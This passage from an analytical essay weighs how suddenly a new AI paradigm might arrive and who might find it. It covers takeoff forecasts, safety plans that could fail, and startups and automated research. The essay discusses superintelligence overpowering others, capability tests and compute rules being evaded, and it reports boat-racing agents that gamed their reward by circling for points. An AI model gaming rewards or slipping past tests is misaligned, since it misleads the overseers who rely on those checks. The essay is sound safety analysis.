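A few people at a large company might well find the method first, as happened with the transformer, even though Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once the method was known.

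The conclusion also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of $0.7^4$, or 24%. Greenblatt's estimate of about 3% is much lower, but it is for a narrower claim than Byrnes's. It is the chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a richer group has built powerful AI. This excludes anything that takes between two weeks and two years. Greenblatt gives a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% to such a jump at any time before extremely capable superintelligence.

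### The premises after 2025

The premise about LLMs has been tested hardest since Byrnes wrote. He expected LLMs to remain ordinary productivity tools, like search engines or programming libraries, rather than become researchers themselves. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain why a better learning method might exist without anybody having found it. When he wrote, a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and he doubted that billions would necessarily have done so, but the hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026.

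The proof doesn't refute the point he was making with the example. Nobody found a proof for 167 years even though one was possible all along, so a long and well-rewarded search can miss something that exists. But the proof does weaken his suggestion that money might not help, because it was one result of the billions that companies spent on AI in general.

It counts more clearly against his expectation about LLMs, because a search engine can't help settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer since 1859. He could still reply that mathematics is unusually easy to practise because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check a business plan in the same way. The Riemann hypothesis result is therefore little evidence about whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company alone, and no evidence about how the cortex works or how many chips a copy of it would need. AI systems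 may also find the new method themselves, but Byrnes says this would hardly change what happens afterwards.

Better LLMs make his estimate of 0 to 2 years easier to believe but less alarming. He counts from when the new method first does something that LLMs can't, and as LLMs improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence. The new system would also be less far ahead of the AI that everybody else already had, and that lead is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

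The other premises have had no comparable test. Nobody has built a brain-like system that does important work LLMs can't, and the small reasoning models that competed with LLMs on puzzles in 2025 soon fell far behind.

### If Byrnes is right

Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be indifferent to whether people live or die unless someone comes up with a new idea. If it also arrives as suddenly as he thinks, safety researchers will need to find a way to give it acceptable goals, and develop procedures for testing it in isolation, while the method is still an obscure research topic. He therefore studies the brain, which is the only working example of such a method.

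Several current safety plans would fail. Many researchers hope to use AI to help make more powerful AI safe, but by the time the new systems could help with that, it would be easier to turn them into superintelligence. Tests of dangerous abilities would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer a week later.

Regulation would be difficult, because governments could watch every large data centre and still miss a project that used ten chips. They would have to control researchers who experiment with tiny models and publish the results, which Byrnes considers hopeless. He mentions that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. Campaigns against LLMs could make things worse, because people trying to replace LLMs can present their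 work as the safer alternative.

A deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group were far ahead, kept its method secret and used its lead for testing. He thinks this might add months, but not years. The group would also control something that could overpower or outbid everyone else, and he sees no realistic way to avoid that.

### If he is wrong

If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, people will see weaker versions first and have time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's forecast in terms of the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one. People would notice annual growth rising from about 3% to 19% before it reached 100%.

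Safety researchers could then study systems similar to the dangerous ones and use them as assistants. Mistakes would do damage while there was still time to correct them. A gradual transition could still be fast. Greenblatt mostly expects it to take between six months and a few years.

Rules based on compute would also work for a while, since only a few organisations could train the first powerful systems. How long depends on how fast the required compute falls. Suppose it has to fall a thousandfold before a small group can afford a training run. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take six to seven years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 20-fold fall over one year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. If a 20-fold fall continued every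 year, the rules would stop working after little more than two years. Both estimates are based on LLMs, and a new method might improve at a different rate.

Some of the work Byrnes asks for would be useful in either case, including research on how to give a brain-like system acceptable goals. He also suggests governments announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. Greenblatt thinks the basement scenario is very unlikely, but he says people working on AI safety tend to underrate the chance of a sudden large jump.

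## When might the next paradigm come, and who might find it?

Byrnes's estimate of two years or less doesn't include the time it takes to find the new method, and he doesn't estimate when that might happen. Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in Astral Codex Ten's essay on new paradigms, using little more than the date of the last comparable advance.

### Forecasting from the last advance

Alexander was answering people who believe LLMs can never match human abilities and conclude that human-level AI must be far off. He thinks the timing depends on how different the replacement for LLMs has to be. Yann LeCun expects the replacement to use deep learning but not LLMs, which suggests a change about as large as the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, expects deep learning combined with something else, which might take a change as large as deep learning was.

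To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. Suppose we live at a random moment in the gap between two major advances, so that the fraction $u$ of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If $a$ years have passed since the last advance, the whole gap is $a/u$ years long. We will wait more than $t$ further years if $a/u > a + t$, which means $u < a/(a+t)$. Therefore

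$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}.$$

This probability is one half when $t = a$, so the median wait is $a$. It is three quarters when $t = a/3$, so there is a 25% chance of a wait shorter than $a/3$. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, which gives a median wait of nine years for a comparable advance and a 25% chance of one within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and just over five. He concludes that even someone who insists on a new paradigm should give it about a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

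The answer depends heavily on which advance is chosen as the last comparable one. The first row of this table gives about 1988 as the date of the move from hand-written rules to learning from examples. The other dates are Alexander's.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples, about 1988 | 38 | 13 years | 38 years | 114 years | 10% |
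| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 20% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 31% |
| Human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years | 50% |
| Reasoning at length before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 67% |

The formula can't help with this choice. It also fits almost any history. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning, so someone using the formula in 1976 would have expected a nine-year wait, but deep learning came 34 years later. Someone using it in 2016 would have expected to wait six years for the transformer, which came the next year. Under the formula, there was a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 years in the first case and a 14% chance of waiting a year or less in the second, so neither result is strong evidence against it.

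Using the whole list instead of its latest entry doesn't help much in predicting when the next paradigm will come. If we date the first of the six landmarks to 1958, they are an average of 13 years apart. If such advances come at random at a steady rate, these five gaps are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 6 to 41 years. The gaps also depend on which landmarks we include. Adding the 1986 paper on backpropagation would split the longest gap in two, and the recent landmarks may be close together partly because people remember recent steps in more detail.

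Another difficulty is that we can count only from the last recognised advance. Many language researchers took more than a year to see the transformer's importance, and diffusion models remained obscure for five years. The next paradigm could therefore already be described in a paper that few people have read.

Alexander regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait. Good ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. AI research, however, has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to contribute to it. This argument is reasonable for progress in general, but less so for replacing the established method, because most of the new researchers work on LLMs. Another thousand people improving LLMs might do very little to bring a replacement closer.

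### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends. The group started from around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

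The study measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record rises from $y_0$ to $y_1$ over $T$ years, and progress had been running at $r$ per year, the size of the discontinuity is

$$\frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - T.$$

AI Impacts measured the size of a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it put progress. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

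*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the atomic bomb and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Twelve of the 38 trends contained such a jump. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. Grace adds that much of the data is somewhat unreliable, but expects the broad outlines to hold.

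Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 before AlexNet cut it by another 10.5. On a straight-line trend, that is

$$\frac{10.5}{2.4} - 1 \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

ahead of schedule. Two earlier contests are a very poor basis for a trend, so the exact figure means little. But it does show that a field can give up its main method without a spectacular jump in performance. The study is therefore evidence about how suddenly abilities might rise, and hardly any evidence about when a new method will appear.

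Some of the causes Grace describes are still relevant to AI. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed much faster than ships for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first had the range to cross nonstop. It flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A challenger that can't yet do anything useful might also overtake LLMs all at once, much as Byrnes expects. But people who followed the aircraft records could see planes improving, and Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump caused by intercontinental missiles.

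Superconductors are a closer parallel to the history of AI. The first material in the new family, found in 1986, was surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. The large jump in the record temperature for superconductivity came a year later, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace takes this as a case where a new technology speeds up progress more than it produces a single leap. The transformer was similar in that its advantage over recurrent networks grew with compute.

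### Is anything missing?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure than LeCun that LLMs need a successor. He thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and Transformer reports that he gives a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. This is an estimate of whether AI needs new ideas, without a date. If we assume that at most one idea is missing and that it is as hard to find as the transformer, Alexander's rule gives

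$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%$$

as the chance that three years from now nobody will still be waiting for it. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because Hassabis's "big ideas" could be much smaller than the transformer. If two ideas are missing, the chance is lower.

### The companies betting on something else

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, one of several young companies started by well-known researchers who think larger LLMs will not be enough but disagree about what is missing.

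LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs. As Fortune (2025) reports, he wants to build world models, systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves, so his design predicts only a summary. In simplified form, a network $f$ turns the present scene $x$ and a later scene $y$ into short lists of numbers, and a second network $g$ learns to get from one to the other by reducing

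$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2 .$$

Training needs a safeguard, because a network that gave every scene the same list of numbers would make no prediction errors. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of this design built by LeCun's former colleagues at Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command. An agent with a good world model could try out actions in simulation and avoid a lot of costly trial and error. Suitable data may be hard to get, and some startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

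David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence relies on reinforcement learning. According to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), its goal is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned several board games without human examples. Success is much harder to define outside games. Even in a video game, when OpenAI researchers trained programs to race boats and rewarded them for hitting targets along the route, the programs learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

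Jerry Tworek used to expect reinforcement learning to supply the last missing piece for LLMs, and in 2024 he thought human-level AI might arrive the next year. He left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years because he felt he could no longer do this kind of fundamental research there, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with both founders, gives their reasons.

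Tworek's main complaint is that LLMs stop learning after release. A model can use new information in its prompt, but it loses that information when the conversation ends. Developers can keep adjusting the weights, but this takes a lot of data and may damage what the model has already learned. He wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from a few experiences and remember the results. Anil's concern is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, so it can do more calculation steps only by writing out more tokens. He regards long written reasoning as a patch for this limit. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer altogether, and Anil thinks an architecture that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value.

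| Company | Led by | Main idea | People | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and Alexandre LeBrun | World models | 12 employees, March 2026 | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience | 7 co-founders, September 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek | Architectures that keep learning | – | $100 million, reportedly |
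| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | Automated experiments | 43 in the founding team | $1.2 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | – | $13.5 million in March 2026 |

The staff figure for AMI Labs comes from heise's *World model instead of LLM*, and the funding figure from Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that Tworek's company was in early talks in May 2026 to raise another $300 million to $500 million. Discovery Loop differs slightly because it doesn't reject LLMs. Dean, Google's former head of AI, founded it in August 2026 with three others, including Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who wrote the 2014 translation paper with Sutskever. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company has already run more than 5,000 automated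 cycles of experiment and improvement.

These sums mostly show how much investors trust the founders. AMI Labs raised its billion dollars less than three months after it started. LeBrun, its chief executive, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

### Is a billion-dollar startup a small team?

AMI Labs and Ineffable started out close in size to the teams that wrote the famous papers. AMI Labs had twelve employees in March 2026, and the group doing its decisive work may well be smaller. Such companies tend to grow. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) describes separate leaders for science, reinforcement learning, research engineering and computing infrastructure, most of whom presumably plan to hire.

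No small teams of the past had budgets like these. At $2.50 per hour for an H100 running at full speed, all the experiments reported in the transformer paper would cost about $28 today. The experiments behind DeepSeek's latent attention would cost about $108,000, and Ineffable's $1.1 billion would pay for them about 10,000 times. If all of it went to chip time, it would buy about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 80 times the compute used to train GPT-4. But much of it will go to salaries, and real programs use chips far less efficiently.

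Coming up with an idea like the transformer doesn't take a billion dollars, but the money is useful for the next stage, showing that the idea works in a large model. The Toronto speech group relied on Microsoft and Google for this stage, and Google's transformer team relied partly on OpenAI. The new companies want to find a method and scale it up themselves, which would let them keep more of the profit but also means committing a lot of money before there is much evidence that the method works.

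The founders of AMI Labs and Ineffable no longer work for the large laboratories, but their companies still depend partly on large companies. Nvidia and Samsung invested in AMI Labs, and Ineffable gets computing power through a partnership with Google Cloud. The founders also aren't outsiders in the way that newcomers to a biomedical subfield are. Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind for more than a decade, and LeCun founded Meta's AI laboratory. Their companies resemble small research groups with a large laboratory's budget. Unreasonable Labs, with about a hundredth of the money, is closer to the traditional small team. Its first published success was a design for a strong, flexible printed sheet modelled on butterfly wings, but two journalists got something similar when they gave the problem to an ordinary LLM.

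The large laboratories are looking for alternatives too. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, to study new architectures. DeepMind announced plans for large world models in early 2025, and its Genie 3 can generate a realistic environment from a written description. The environments last only a few minutes and allow few actions, and the head of a competing startup compares current world models to GPT-2. Still, these projects are evidence against a strict version of Alexander's view that leading laboratories won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. The laboratories seem willing to pay for the research, though they may not base their main models on it. If a startup publishes a promising method, these laboratories will already employ people who can understand and test it.

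### AI systems as researchers

The next method may also come from an AI system. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It has eight research tasks, including selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested chooses each experiment and describes it in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports what happened. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

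Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding model. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

$$M = \frac{\text{compute the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{compute the model needed to reach it}},$$

where the score is the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, then $M = 2$. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, and one with an expert cost $9,123.

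The quality of the final results has risen more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved more at reaching good results quickly than at reaching much better ones. They also have weaknesses as experimenters. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while a leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

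The test leaves out choosing which problem to solve, the part of research most relevant to a new paradigm. The tasks also provide quick and reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

They also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed a component in an important way. None contained an important component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either. Of those, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components, and 8% changed one in an important way. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent such a component, so these results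 are weak evidence that models can't.

Jaffe and Sherburn also cite 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI agents are already automating a large amount of research and development inside the leading laboratories. This work can include tasks that don't require an original idea, such as writing code and running experiments.

### An overturned assumption in computer science

In October 2026 an AI system overturned an assumption that a branch of theoretical computer science had relied on. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent. Many researchers assumed that nobody could, and used that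 assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In practice this saves almost nothing. For a billion numbers, the first improvement is a factor of

$$(10^9)^{0.0008} \approx 1.017,$$

or under 2%, ignoring constant factors. But any lower exponent disproves the assumption. Researchers had also shown that a faster method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would speed up many others, so one new algorithm improved all of them at once.

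An unreleased Anthropic model found the original algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some constructions in cryptography, but it produced the algorithm instead, in a session with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm under a confidentiality agreement with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who work at Columbia and MIT. They simplified and extended it, and an Anthropic model later checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

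Like AlexNet, the algorithm was built from old ideas. It modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses an identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's terms, the algorithm would probably count as a changed component, so a model may be able to overturn what a field believes without inventing an entirely new component.

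Other people built on the result within weeks. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and two colleagues at the University of Illinois (2026), presents a different and much shorter solution for 3SUM. It also disproves a related assumption about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which the original approach did not seem able to disprove. The paper mentions two other people who had already used swarms of AI agents to cut the explanation of the main step from about 18 pages to seven. An anonymous user had also posted an AI-generated solution online, checked by Lean but without a written explanation.

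A new learning method would be harder to check than a proof in theoretical computer science, because a computer can verify the proof, while the method needs experiments, and small ones can mislead. A model could still propose many more ideas than a human group and test them on small networks, which is roughly what Discovery Loop and Core Automation hope to do.

### Who gains from automated research?

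Cheap AI agents help small groups by doing research work they couldn't afford to hire people for. At TasteVal's prices, $100,000 would pay for about 11 runs with an expert or 350 with Opus 5.5. Three people could therefore try far more ideas than the Toronto group could in 2012. Tworek's stated aim is for small teams with AI agents to do what used to take whole organisations.

But cheap labour also makes compute more important. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100, which is about 1% of an expert's run and about a third of the model's. Once AI systems do most of the work, a group's output depends mainly on how many chips it can run, and the large laboratories have far more of them. They also use their best models before anyone else can. If the TasteVal multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory with a model six months ahead and 1,000 times as many chips has

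$$2^{6/3} \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}000$$

times the effective compute for experiments. This overstates the advantage somewhat, because TasteVal measured runs on a single chip, and a thousand simultaneous experiments teach less than a thousand done one after another.

The history of 3SUM fits both views. The company with the unreleased model found the result first, and small groups then quickly simplified and extended it, which they could do because Anthropic let the two professors publish it. A company that found a better way to train AI would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, and outsiders would have to rediscover it with weaker models.

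Automated research makes author counts even less informative. One employee and one model found the 3SUM algorithm, and the model came from a company that had spent billions of dollars on AI. Two professors who had not made the original discovery wrote the paper, so by author count this was a very small team.

Experts disagree on whether LLMs will find their own successor. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that an LLM might discover how to make AI learn continually. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks LLMs will struggle to get outside the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If such systems tripled the pace of the search, Alexander's median of nine years would fall to three, and his 25% chance would apply to the next year. But they would also improve LLMs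 faster, which would give companies less reason to replace them.
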